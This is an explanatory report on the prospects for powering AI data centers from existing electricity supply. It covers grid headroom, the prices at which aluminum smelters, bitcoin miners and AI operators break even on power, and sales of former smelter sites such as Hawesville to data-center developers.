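# Diverting existing electricity to AI instead of building new generation

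## What does it mean to power AI from existing electricity supply?

AI data centers house specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. They draw electricity around the clock, and a developer can usually build one faster than a utility can build the power plant or transmission line to supply it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. An operator who cannot wait that long can turn to diversion, which means powering AI from existing plants by displacing another user, running those plants in hours when they would otherwise be idle, or moving to where there is surplus power.

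### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount of electricity it uses over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so something that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. Dividing a yearly figure in TWh by 8.76 gives the average power in GW.

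The largest single AI site can draw roughly one gigawatt today. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Load is the power a user or a whole system draws at a given moment, and the peak is the highest load over a period, usually a year. The load factor is average load divided by peak load. A home with an air conditioner has a low load factor. Data centers have very high load factors, which is probably why US utilities expect energy use to grow faster than peak demand, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025).

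### Why a grid has idle plants in most hours

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and storage is still small relative to demand, so planners build enough capacity for the hour of the year when demand peaks. They also keep a reserve margin, which is generating capacity above the expected peak, to cover plant failures and extreme weather.

An imaginary grid has a peak load of 100 GW, an average load of 60 GW and a reserve margin of 15 percent. It needs 115 GW of dependable capacity, of which 55 GW is idle on average. A new data center then adds a constant 5 GW of load. The existing plants can easily serve it in an ordinary hour, but in the peak hour total load rises to 105 GW, and planners need almost 6 GW of extra capacity to keep their margin. If the data center switches off for that hour, the peak stays at 100 GW and the grid needs no new plants. Headroom is the amount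 of new load that existing plants can serve if that load switches off at peak hours, and estimates of its size differ considerably.

The real US grid also has much more capacity than it uses on average. Data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, which CSIS gives as 4.4 percent of US demand, so the whole country used about 4,000 TWh, an average of about 457 GW. In *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) count about 1,240 GW of generation and storage at the end of 2024. (Johnson and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, or EPRI, a research body of the US power industry.) On average, the country uses a little over a third of what its fleet could deliver at full output.

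Much of the remaining two-thirds is unavailable, because wind and solar plants depend on the weather and every plant needs maintenance. Grid operators therefore count only the share of each plant type's rated capacity that they expect to have at peak demand. PJM, the largest US grid operator, credits nuclear plants with 95 percent of their rated capacity, coal with 84, gas with 78, onshore wind with 34 and solar with 13. CSIS applied those factors to the national fleet and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010, and may have fallen, although rated capacity had risen by 172 GW. The adjustment is rough, since other operators use different factors.

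Coal shows how a country can have plenty of idle plant and still be short of power. The US coal fleet, 188 GW at the end of 2024, ran at 42 percent of its full output in 2023. At 90 percent, the ceiling that Johnson and colleagues set for coal plants in their model, the same fleet would yield about 790 TWh more a year. That happens to equal the upper end of the 2030 range for all US data centers in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). Yet CSIS maintains that the country has effectively no spare capacity. Both can be true. The 790 TWh is energy spread over the year, much of it at night and in mild weather, whereas the shortage concerns the peak, for which planners already count on those coal plants. (Running them harder also wears them out sooner, and many are over 40 years old.)

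### The three routes

An AI operator can displace an existing electricity user, such as an aluminum smelter or a bitcoin miner, by outbidding it for power or by paying its owner to stop and hand over the site. If the data center draws the same power as the old user did, total load and peak load stay the same. How much power AI can get this way depends on how much such users draw and on their break-even power price, the highest price at which they still cover their running costs.

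Using idle hours is different because the data center adds to everyone else's demand. The data center's operator agrees to draw less from the grid when demand peaks, which is called load curtailment. It can do this by computing less or by switching to batteries and generators behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of the grid connection. In all other hours, existing plants run more and burn more fuel.

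The operator can also move to where power is in surplus. Some regions can generate more electricity than their users need or their transmission lines can carry away, so some of their wind, solar or hydro output is curtailed, meaning it goes unused. This option suits training models better than serving users, because a training site doesn't need to be near users. According to CSIS, developers of training sites are already looking for new regions where they can get power sooner.

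Several options presented as ways around the grid involve building new generation. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Those plants need turbines, which are already scarce. Keeping an old coal plant open is harder to classify. It adds nothing to the grid's current capacity, but a utility must replace a plant before retiring it, so postponing the retirement leaves more of the new plants for data centers.

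### Energy, capacity and connection

Diverting existing electricity supply to AI can transfer three separate things: energy, peak capacity, and a grid connection. Energy is the electricity delivered each hour. Peak capacity is a claim on power plants during the few hours when demand is highest. A grid connection is the physical link and the legal right to draw a stated amount of power at a site. A buyer of firm power, which the supplier must deliver at all hours, including peaks, needs all three.

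A running smelter that shuts down and hands over its supply provides energy, capacity and a grid connection. A smelter that closed years ago provides only the connection, because the plants that once served it have since found other customers or closed. A data center that opens on the old site with a 400 MW connection therefore adds 400 MW of load to the grid, just as it would on an undeveloped site. The substation and the right to use it may save the developer years of waiting, which is worth a lot of money, but they generate no electricity, so a news report that counts the old smelter's megawatts as power found for AI is mistaken. If the smelter closed last month and nobody has yet claimed the output of the plants that served it, the energy and capacity may still be available to buy.

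| Source of supply | Energy | Capacity at the peak | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running factory that stops and hands over its supply | Yes | Yes, up to what it drew at the peak | Yes |
| Factory that closed years ago | No | No | Often, if the rights survive |
| Idle hours of existing plants | Yes, outside the peaks | No | The operator needs one |
| Wasted wind, solar or hydro output | Only in surplus hours | Little or none | The operator needs one |

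There are also tradeoffs between the columns. The IEA recommends that grid operators explore non-firm connections, which let a data center connect sooner if it gives up guaranteed power at times of peak demand. A data center's connection can also exceed its actual load, because data centers often start with a larger connection than they need and add servers over time.

### How much power AI uses now

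The most widely used estimate of the world's AI data-center capacity is 29.6 GW at the end of 2025, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Epoch AI calculated the figure by adding up the rated maximum power of the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, which came to 11.8 GW, and multiplying by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. No later estimate is as exact. In July 2026 Epoch AI put the total at "tens of gigawatts", with a large share in the United States.

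The 29.6 GW figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every chip sold is installed and running at full power. Part of the last quarter's figure is also extrapolated. Epoch AI separately estimated that chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) had left the factories by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. Multiplying 29.6 GW by 8.76 to get AI's 2025 electricity use in terawatt-hours would greatly overstate it, especially because the installed total was only 13.5 GW at the start of the year.

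The IEA is the better source for energy actually used, though its headline figure covers all data centers, not just those used for AI. They used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, and the agency expects about 950 TWh in 2030. It puts the 2030 figure at around 3 percent of world demand, which implies a world total near 32,000 TWh, or 3,600 GW on average. AI's 30 GW is less than 1 percent of that. But data centers' electricity use rose 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for all electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and use at AI-focused sites rose by half.

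The size of US data centers in 2024 can be given as capacity, load or energy use. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues give 35–44 GW of nominal capacity for computing equipment. The load was about half that, at 21–22 GW in slides by EPRI (2026), and the energy used over the year was 177–192 TWh. The capacity figure is closest to what companies announce, and Blanford and colleagues warn against reading announced capacity as a forecast of peak load. Their figures also include cryptocurrency mining. Most of the electricity goes to ordinary computing, and EPRI attributes only 15–25 percent to AI.

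AI's own share in gigawatts is less certain. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), for which Epoch AI prepared the forecasts, estimated US AI capacity at about 5 GW in August 2025 and projected that it could pass 50 GW by 2030. The chip-sales series in the Stanford report puts global AI capacity at 22 GW in mid-2025, so the 5 GW estimate looks low unless the United States held less than a quarter of the chips.

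The most useful projection is EPRI's medium one, which Johnson and colleagues report as 71 GW of US data-center peak load in 2030, including 49 GW added since 2024. It assumes that developers complete every project now under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. Under other completion rates, the new load ranges from 24 to 71 GW. An added load of 49 GW equals about 4 percent of the 1,240 GW generating fleet, but if it ran constantly all year, it would use about 430 TWh, more than a tenth of US electricity use in 2023.

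Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), which works from equipment shipments instead of building projects, projects that data centers will use 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, close to the 13 percent in EPRI's medium case. Utility forecasts collected by Grid Strategies are far higher, adding up to 166 GW of peak growth over five years. Data centers account for about 55 percent of that growth, or some 91 GW, which is more than even EPRI's high case. Since the laboratory and EPRI reach similar results by separate methods, 49 GW seems the safer number to measure diversion against.

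### Why this matters for AI scenarios

People who write scenarios of fast AI growth have to say where the electricity comes from. By Epoch AI's count, installed AI capacity rose 2.2-fold in 2025, and doubling every year from 30 GW would take it past the average load of the entire United States in four years. The build-rate limit is the most new generating capacity that can be completed in a year. In 2025, CSIS judged that a developer who ordered a gas turbine then was unlikely to have it running before 2030. A scenario that relies only on new plants therefore reaches the build-rate limit early, and using existing supply is the obvious way to delay that.

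The value of the postponement depends on whether power is what limits AI, and the sources disagree about that. CSIS calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on US computing. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and colleagues say they think power is less of a bottleneck than most people suppose. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last through at least the end of 2027. As long as chips are scarcer than power, extra gigawatts from a smelter or a coal plant would add little computing.

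## Can AI operators outbid other electricity users?

An AI operator who wants the power used by a smelter or a bitcoin miner has to offer more than that power is worth to its present user. Estimates based on 2026 prices of what a megawatt-hour is worth to each kind of user show that US aluminum smelters can bid more than is commonly thought. Many people assume that AI operators can easily outbid existing users. The Reuters columnist Andy Home (2025), for example, wrote that smelters compete for electricity with technology companies "willing to pay almost anything" for it.

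### Aluminum smelters

A smelter makes aluminum by passing an electric current through a hot salt bath in which it has dissolved alumina, a white powder. Each tonne of metal takes about 14 to 15 MWh. The most that a running smelter can pay for power without losing cash is therefore:

Break-even power price = (metal price − non-power cost per tonne) ÷ 14 to 15 MWh per tonne

US aluminum buyers pay the world price from the London Metal Exchange (LME) plus the Midwest premium, a surcharge for US delivery. Most of that premium now reflects the 50 percent US import tariff. In November 2026 the chief executive of Century Aluminum, which runs smelters in the United States and Iceland, put the LME price at about $3,175 a tonne and the premium at about $1.12 a pound, according to Benzinga's *Century Aluminum Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The premium equals about $2,470 a tonne, so the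 full US price was about $5,640 a tonne.

Non-power costs are harder to find, but the accounts of Alcoa, another US producer, allow a rough estimate. *Alcoa überrascht* (Hammer, 2026) reports that Alcoa received $4,527 a tonne in the third quarter of 2026 and that its aluminum division earned $862 million before interest, taxes and depreciation. The company expects to sell about 2.7 million tonnes this year, or 675,000 a quarter, so it earned about $1,280 on each tonne and spent about $3,250. If we assume it paid $40 per MWh for power, electricity made up $580 of that spending, and alumina, carbon, labor and everything else cost the remaining $2,700 or so.

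At those costs, a US smelter breaks even at $196–210 per MWh. Century earned $332 million on 173,500 tonnes in the third quarter, so its power could have cost about $130 more per MWh before those earnings disappeared. If it pays $40–50 now, it breaks even at a slightly lower price, around $170–180.

Nearly all of this depends on the import tariff. The Midwest premium is worth about $170 per MWh, and without it a smelter with the same costs would break even at a power price of $32–34 per MWh. A low-cost smelter abroad could pay more than that. The LME price has also since fallen to about $2,880 per tonne on November 26, according to *Aluminiumpreis* (2026), which lowers every smelter's bid by another $20 per MWh.

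### Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses, called hashes, per second, and the network pays them in bitcoin according to their share of all the guessing. The industry quotes their revenue as the hashprice, which is the dollars earned per day by one petahash per second (PH/s) of computing. Manufacturers rate the machines in joules per terahash (J/TH). A petahash is 1,000 terahashes, so 1 PH/s at an efficiency of 16 J/TH draws 16 kW and uses 0.384 MWh a day. In general:

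Revenue per MWh = hashprice ÷ (0.024 × efficiency in J/TH)

CleanSpark (2026), a large US miner, reports a peak fleet efficiency of 16.07 J/TH. A fleet that efficient earned $102 per MWh on August 31, when the hashprice was $39.36 (Farahani, *Hashrate Index Roundup (August 31, 2026)*, 2026), and $67 by November 30, when the hashprice had dropped to about $25.7 (CoinLab, *Bitcoin hashprice explained*, 2026). Over the same period, revenue from older machines, at 25–38 J/TH, fell from $51 to about $33 per MWh.

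These are revenues, so a miner's break-even power price is somewhat lower after paying for repairs and staff. They are also very unstable. In August, forward prices implied an average hashprice of $37.59 over the next six months, but three months later the actual hashprice was almost a third lower. An AI operator that a miner outbids in one season may therefore win in the next with the same offer.

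### AI data centers

Epoch AI models a data center with 1 GW of Nvidia servers and estimates its full yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment, or about $970 per MWh if the equipment runs at full power all year. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), estimates that a contract for TPUs, Google's AI chips, costs roughly $12 billion a year for 1.2 GW, or about $1,140 per MWh on the same basis. Buyers who pay such sums presumably expect the computing to be worth at least as much.

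The venture investor Tunguz estimates that the AI developer Anthropic takes in $50 million per megawatt in 2026, against computing costs of $10–15 million. At that rate, Anthropic would earn about $5,700 per MWh and could pay thousands of dollars per MWh for power while still covering its computing costs.

Anthropic's overall profit is much thinner. In its first profitable quarter it made $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, a margin of about 5%, because training and salaries absorbed most of the rest. On revenue of $5,700 per megawatt-hour, that margin is about $290, so an electricity price increase of that size would have wiped out the profit. (The true figure is lower if the $50 million counts only the megawatts that serve customers.) By this measure, an AI developer's bid is not vastly higher than a US smelter's. But Anthropic chooses how much to spend on training, and companies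 that expect fast growth will accept losses for years, so current profit is a poor guide to what they would pay.

| User | Inputs | Dollars per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| US smelter, break-even price | Metal at $5,640 a tonne, non-power cost of $2,700 | 196–210 |
| Same smelter without the Midwest premium, break-even price | Metal at $3,175 a tonne | 32–34 |
| Bitcoin miner at 16.07 J/TH, revenue | Hashprice of $39.36 in August and $25.7 in November | 102, then 67 |
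| AI data center, full cost | $8.5 billion per GW a year | 970 |
| AI developer, revenue | $50 billion per GW a year | 5,700 |

Electricity is a small part of what AI costs. At $50 per MWh, a megawatt of power for a year costs $438,000, or about 5 percent of Epoch AI's $8.5 million. At $100 it is about 10 percent, and cooling adds a little to both. For a miner with CleanSpark's machines, power at $50 would take three-quarters of November revenue. For the smelter above, power at $40 is 18 percent of costs. If the price doubles from $50 to $100, the miner has to switch off, while the AI operator's total cost rises by about 5 percent.

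### What buyers have actually offered

Reported prices are far below these ceilings. According to Gallucci's *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power*, the Aluminum Association, a US trade group, estimated in 2025 that a company could justify building a smelter only with power at or below $40 per MWh for 20 years. New US wind and solar contracts then cost $50–60. Microsoft and other technology companies had signaled that they would pay more than $100 for power from nuclear and gas plants. The $100 figure reflects willingness to pay, not a signed contract, but it is two and a half times the aluminum industry's stated limit.

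An existing smelter can break even with power at $200 a megawatt-hour at this year's metal price, but a new one needs power at $40 because its owners must also recover the cost of construction. The smelter that Emirates Global Aluminium planned for Oklahoma would have cost $4 billion and produced 600,000 tonnes a year. A 10 percent annual return on that money would add about $46 per megawatt-hour to its costs. The owners of a new smelter also can't count on a 50 percent import tariff lasting 20 years.

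A running US smelter should be able to match an offer of $100 for as long as the premium holds, and Century's behavior fits that. The company secured power for its Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina through 2031, which it called a critical step toward restarting idle capacity there (Century Aluminum, 2025). By autumn 2026, all its plants had returned to full capacity for the first time in over a decade.

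Century closed its aluminum smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022, when energy prices soared, and sold the idle site in early 2026 to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned data-center developer. Home (2026), in *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*, took the sale as evidence that AI is winning the competition for power, since even a US metal price of $5,300 a tonne had not saved the plant. That conclusion is fair for idle smelters, which need a new power contract and money to restart. Alcoa put the cost of restarting one 54,000-tonne line in Indiana at about $100 million, over a couple of years. But the sale doesn't show that AI can outbid smelters that are still running.

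The sale also shows how little a site adds to the cost of AI. Century Aluminum (2026) reported a gain of $287.9 million on Hawesville, and *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the site has about 480 MW of power available. The gain equals about $600,000 per megawatt, or less than $5 per MWh over 15 years of constant use.

### Would technology companies pay almost anything?

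AI operators probably would outbid other electricity users for a few hours. A company with installed chips but no electricity still bears almost all of the $970 per MWh, so paying several hundred dollars per MWh for power is better than leaving the chips idle, if the computing earns enough to cover its cost. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers, writes that Microsoft has a "giant incentive" to obtain as many megawatts as it can, as fast as it can.

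Power contracts last for many years, though, so the extra payments add up. Paying an extra $50 per MWh for 1 GW over 20 years costs $8.8 billion before discounting, which is more than the full cost of running the data center for a year. A company that accepts such a contract to open one year earlier has to earn at least that much extra from the early start. Its alternatives include installing gas turbines on site and building in a different region, and it has no reason to pay more than the cheapest of them. The reported $100 therefore reflects the cost of power elsewhere more than the amount AI companies could afford.

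Part of the premium for fast power goes to whoever owns a site with a grid connection. Frances (2026) reported in *Bitcoin News Today* that Hut 8, another bitcoin miner, signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease for 245 MW with Fluidstack. Spread over every hour of the lease, the rent is about $217 per MWh, over three times what an efficient miner earned in November. Part of that rent has to cover the AI buildings, which cost $8–15 million per megawatt, or $61–114 per MWh over the lease before interest.

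The asset manager CoinShares estimates that AI earns yearly profits of about $1.5 million per megawatt and bitcoin mining about $0.5 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. That is about $171 per MWh for AI and $57 for mining, so many miners convert their own sites to AI instead of waiting for someone to outbid them.

Home's phrase therefore reasonably describes what AI companies could pay in an emergency, but the reported prices offer little support for it as a description of what they do pay for long-term power.

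### Why the highest bid often fails

AI operators may be unable to outbid other electricity users, however much they offer. In much of the United States, one utility owns the power plants and the wires. It doesn't auction its output but sells it at rates that a state commission approves, mainly on the basis of cost. An AI operator pays the published rate or negotiates a special contract, which the commission usually has to approve, and then waits for capacity like any other new customer. The utility also has a duty to serve, meaning that it must supply the customers in its territory on the approved terms, so it can't disconnect a factory or a town because a data center offers twice the price. AI demand may still raise what those customers pay.

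In competitive wholesale markets, generators can sell to whoever pays most. Century's smelter at Sebree, Kentucky, is exposed to market prices at the Indiana Hub, a trading point on the Midwestern grid, and its power costs rose in the summer heat of 2026. If data centers push up the hub price, Sebree pays more, even though no AI company has made an offer for its power.

A long contract protects a user from being outbid until it expires. Mt. Holly's agreement runs until 2031. In Quebec, where the government-owned utility Hydro-Québec supplies smelters from its dams, the power price often follows the price of aluminum, Gallucci reports. Smelters there pay less when aluminum is cheap, so a slump that would force other plants to close may not free any power. A smelter may still have to shut down if it cannot renew its contract. The mining company South32 announced that it would idle its Mozal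 smelter in Mozambique by March 2026 because it could not secure a new power deal, according to Euro2day's *Στο πιο υψηλό από το 2022 το αλουμίνιο*.

Governments also steer cheap power toward employers. Oklahoma offered Emirates Global Aluminium more than $275 million in incentives, including power discounts, for its smelter, now a joint venture with Century. The head of the state's commerce department told Plautz that factories matter because they "provide jobs for regular Oklahomans". Century expects the smelter to create over 1,000 permanent jobs, whereas the data center at Hawesville should bring only a fraction of the jobs Kentucky had hoped to get from a new smelter. Even with this political support, Century was still working on the final documents of the Oklahoma power contract in November 2026.

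Some industrial users own their power plants, so no supplier can sell the output to someone else. Century's alumina refinery in Jamaica, for example, started its own new turbine in August 2026 to avoid buying expensive grid power. These owners can sell their power if they have a connection that can export it, but they gain only when a buyer offers more than their break-even price.

### When a user can resell its power

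Most US customers of a regulated utility can't resell electricity. The utility sells it for use at a particular site, and its terms commonly forbid resale. State law may also treat anyone who supplies a neighbor as a utility, which needs its own permission to operate. When a customer closes, the utility keeps the power and can use it for other customers or sell it on the wholesale market. The departing customer gets nothing and may still owe minimum payments.

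A user in a competitive market such as Texas has more freedom if it has bought a fixed quantity of power in advance, because its contract may let it use less and resell the rest at the market price. Suppose a miner with CleanSpark's machines has bought power at $40 per MWh and the market price rises to $100. After paying for power, the miner would earn $27 per MWh by mining at the November hashprice, or $60 by switching off and reselling. A US smelter with the same contract would keep running, since it earns about $160 per MWh from its metal after paying for power. If the Midwest premium disappeared, the smelter would resell too. Some contracts can also be transferred to a new owner along with the site, usually only if the supplier agrees.

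A user with no right to resell its power may keep consuming it even at a loss. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner converting its sites to AI, had a gross margin of −56 percent on its own mining in the second quarter of 2026. Its managers said they were running the remaining machines only to offset what the company owed under its power contracts until the conversions were complete.

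## How much power could come from aluminum smelters and other heavy industry?

The four aluminum smelters still running in the United States together draw about 1.3 GW. If all four closed and their power went to AI, it would cover less than 3 percent of the 49 GW increase in US data-center load by 2030 in EPRI's medium projection. Smelters abroad and other US heavy industries each use far more electricity, but most of that power would be harder for AI operators to get.

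### US smelters

Counts of the remaining US smelters differ because some include idle plants. Plautz reports that the US Geological Survey counted six in 2025. Century's sale of Hawesville left five, the figure in Home's column, *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*. One of those five, New Madrid in Missouri, stopped production in 2024. S&P Global (2026) counts only the four that make metal, two owned by Alcoa and two by Century. The country had 25 smelters in 2000.

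US smelters made 670,000 tonnes of aluminum in 2024, down from 3.7 million in 2000. Output is probably a little higher now. Alcoa makes about 300,000 tonnes a year in the US, according to its chief financial officer, Molly Beerman, in MarketBeat's *Alcoa Targets 2027 Deal Close, $900 Million in Synergies and Debt Reduction*. Century's Sebree and Mt. Holly plants can each make about 220,000 tonnes, and both are back at full capacity. Together, that is 740,000 tonnes a year, which takes about 11 TWh at 15 MWh per tonne, or an average of 1.27 GW.

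The four existing US smelters together use about 11 TWh of electricity a year. A spokesman for the Aluminum Association told S&P Global that a single smelter needs that much, roughly the same as Boston, but this is true only of a very large new plant. One example is the plant Emirates Global Aluminium and Century plan in Oklahoma, which they have enlarged to 750,000 tonnes a year. If it opens, which Home thinks is unlikely before 2030, it will roughly double the industry's demand for electricity, so US smelting may take more power from the grid when AI developers want it most.

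Little of the existing 1.3 GW is available anyway. Alcoa signed a ten-year contract with the New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, for 240 MW at its operating Massena smelter, starting in April 2026 (Alcoa 2025). Its other US plant, Warrick in Indiana, has its own coal-fired power station. Mt. Holly's contract runs through 2031. That leaves Sebree, which draws about 380 MW and can outbid most offers for its power at this year's metal prices. Beerman said in December 2025 that she didn't think Alcoa's existing smelters were competing directly with data centers, although any new smelter would have to compete with them.

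### Smelters in the rest of the world

World smelting is about 90 times larger. The US Geological Survey estimates that the world produced about 72 million tonnes of primary aluminum (metal made from ore, not scrap) in 2024, 60 percent of it in China. The power figures below are based on an assumed 14 MWh per tonne, close to the world average.

| Country | Output in 2024, million tonnes | Average power, GW |
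|---|---|---|
| China | 43 | 69 |
| United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | 4.3 | 7 |
| India | 4.2 | 7 |
| Russia | 3.8 | 6 |
| Canada | 3.3 | 5 |
| Australia | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Norway | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| United States | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| All others | 9.9 | 16 |
| World | 72 | 115 |

The world's aluminum smelters use about twice as much electricity as its data centers, which used an average of 55 GW in 2025. China's smelters alone use more than all the world's data centers. In principle, a government that put AI above everything else could divert tens of gigawatts from smelters, and only China's government controls that much smelter power.

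An AI company from outside China can't count on any of the Chinese power. Sanctions rule out Russia for most Western companies. Many smelters in India and the Gulf run on their own power stations, so an AI operator would have to buy the station or persuade its owner to sell the electricity. The Gulf figures also predate this year's war. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says Iranian forces bombed smelters in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war. Middle Eastern smelters were restarting by December.

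Canada, Norway, Australia and Iceland are better prospects because they have stable grids and good relations with the United States. Their smelters together use about 11 GW on average. But the mining company Rio Tinto owns many of the dams that supply its Canadian smelters, and Quebec's government sells cheap power to the province's other smelters to keep them there. Obtaining all 11 GW would also require closing every smelter in the four countries.

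### Other heavy industry

Several other industries use a lot of electricity per tonne of product. Electric-arc steel mills use it to melt scrap, and chlor-alkali plants pass it through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda. Producers of silicon and ferroalloys (iron alloys added to steel) smelt ore in electric furnaces, and paper mills need power for grinding, pumping and drying. The figures below are rough estimates, mostly based on recent US output and typical electricity use per tonne.

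| US industry | Electricity per tonne | TWh per year | Average GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelting | 15 MWh | 11 | 1.3 |
| Electric-arc steel | 0.5 MWh | 28 | 3.2 |
| Chlor-alkali | 2.7 MWh of chlorine | 27 | 3.1 |
| Silicon and ferroalloys | 4–12 MWh | 3 | 0.3 |
| Paper, purchased power only | Varies | 50 | 6 |
| All US industry | Varies | 1,030 | 118 |

The first five rows add up to about 14 GW, a little over a quarter of the growth that EPRI projects for data centers. Worldwide, electric-arc steel and chlor-alkali production probably each use 25–30 GW on average.

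AI operators would have trouble getting much of the power that other heavy industries use, because most of these industries earn more from each megawatt-hour than smelters do. Suppose a steel mill and a smelter both make $100 of profit per tonne. The smelter uses 15 MWh per tonne, so it could replace that profit by selling its power for about $7 per MWh more than it pays. The steel mill uses only 0.5 MWh per tonne, so it would need $200 per MWh more than it pays.

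The 118 GW for all industry is only an upper bound. It includes refineries, food plants, car factories and thousands of small workshops, each of which would have to close or shrink. Many draw only a few megawatts, and a developer who wants 400 MW at one site can't get it by combining the supply of a hundred factories in different towns. Electric-arc furnaces run in batches, so a steel mill's average load is well below what its connection can carry. A data center that took over the connection and constantly used its full capacity would need more energy than the mill gave up.

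US industry as a whole isn't expected to free up power either. In the forecasts that Grid Strategies collected, industry and manufacturing add about 30 GW of peak load by 2030.

### What AI developers have bought from smelters

The clearest case is Hawesville, the Kentucky smelter that Century idled in 2022. TeraWulf bought it in February 2026 for $200 million in cash and a 6.8 percent stake in a TeraWulf affiliate, according to a US securities filing by Century that CDRecycler cited. Local officials were still discussing a restart a few months before the sale and turned to other uses for the site only when the talks failed, according to WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026).

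In July TeraWulf leased the planned data center to Anthropic for 20 years. Skibell (2026) reports in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that the project has met local pushback. The first computing power should come online in the second half of 2027 and the full 401 MW by early 2028, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Kentucky Data Center Signs 20-Year Lease at Former Smelter Site* (2026). The 401 MW covers only computing equipment, not cooling and other uses. If the schedule holds, the developer will have gone from purchase to full operation in about two years, compared with the seven-year wait for a connection that CSIS reports in Northern Virginia.

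The Hawesville smelter site gave Anthropic a grid connection but no power plants. In August 2026, Kentucky's utility regulator approved an agreement for up to 482 MW of service. TeraWulf (2026) describes what remained after the smelter closed as "existing transmission capability", and under the agreement the company pays the market cost of its electricity. Because the smelter closed in 2022, all of the data center's load will be new to the Midwestern grid. The director of the county's industrial foundation told WKU Public Radio that the existing capacity should relieve any pressure on other customers' rates. That may be true of transmission costs, since the utilities don't need to rebuild the lines, but the new load could still raise the price of energy and of capacity at peak demand.

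The sale did hurt the aluminum industry in one way, by ending any chance of restarting Hawesville. The idle smelter was the second-largest left in the country and could make 252,000 tonnes a year, which would have taken about 430 MW.

Alcoa has moved more slowly. In February 2026 its chief executive, Bill Oplinger, said the company wanted to sell ten closed or curtailed sites to data-center developers. He expected the first sale by the middle of the year and thought two more could follow quickly, according to Daly's *Alcoa seeks to sell 10 sites to data centres*. The company missed that date, but in October it agreed to sell part of Massena East, a New York smelter that closed in 2014, for up to $315 million. In December Beerman expected that sale to close in about six months, so none of the ten sites had yet changed hands.

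Massena East may not supply AI for a long time. The agreement allows up to seven years for commissioning, and Alcoa will receive only $50–65 million at closing and most of the rest as the data center grows, according to Asianet Newsable's *AA Stock Rises Overnight*. In July 2026, New York's governor also imposed a moratorium on data centers for at least a year, which covers the 635 MW campus planned for the site, according to the gas-industry newsletter Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026).

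An old smelter's size is also a poor guide to how much power its closure released. Massena East had 84,000 tonnes of annual capacity when it closed, which would have drawn about 144 MW. The site's existing equipment can carry 435 MW, according to 凤凰网, and NYDIG, the bitcoin company behind the plan, has applied for another 200 MW. Even if the smelter's power were all still available, it would cover less than a quarter of the 635 MW planned for the campus.

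Alcoa's other sites are at earlier stages. The company has started talks about spare land at Warrick, where the smelter is still running, and a further US site is "progressing", though Beerman did not name it. She also said the plan doesn't depend entirely on data centers. Work is further along at Alcoa's former Eastalco smelter in Maryland, which developers have been turning into a gigawatt-scale data-center park since 2021, with Amazon among its customers, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *«Железо» вместо алюминия*. Eastalco stopped making metal in 2005, so the park's power isn't diverted from smelting.

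New Madrid would be an obvious next candidate. It could make 263,000 tonnes a year, which implies a load of about 450 MW, and it has been idle for less time than most of the others. As of February 2026, its owner, Magnitude 7 Metals, had not indicated its plans.

### Smelters whose power contracts run out

A smelter is easiest to displace when its power contract ends. Mozal, in Mozambique, made roughly 560,000 tonnes of aluminum a year and drew more than 900 MW, most of it from the Cahora Bassa dam. South32 idled the smelter in March 2026 after failing to agree on a price for new supply. In July, a small crew was still preserving the equipment, and South32 was considering selling the plant (de Bruyn, 2026, *South32 to sell most of its aluminium assets to Alcoa Corporation*). Alcoa's agreement to buy most of South32's aluminum businesses excluded Mozal.

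Mozal freed up energy and peak capacity as well as a grid connection, and the power involved was more than Hawesville and Massena East could carry combined. The dispute had nothing to do with AI. An AI developer would need fast data links, reliable transmission and a government willing to give the power to a data center in a country where many homes have no electricity. The dam's output can also go to other customers in Mozambique and South Africa, so the opportunity won't last indefinitely.

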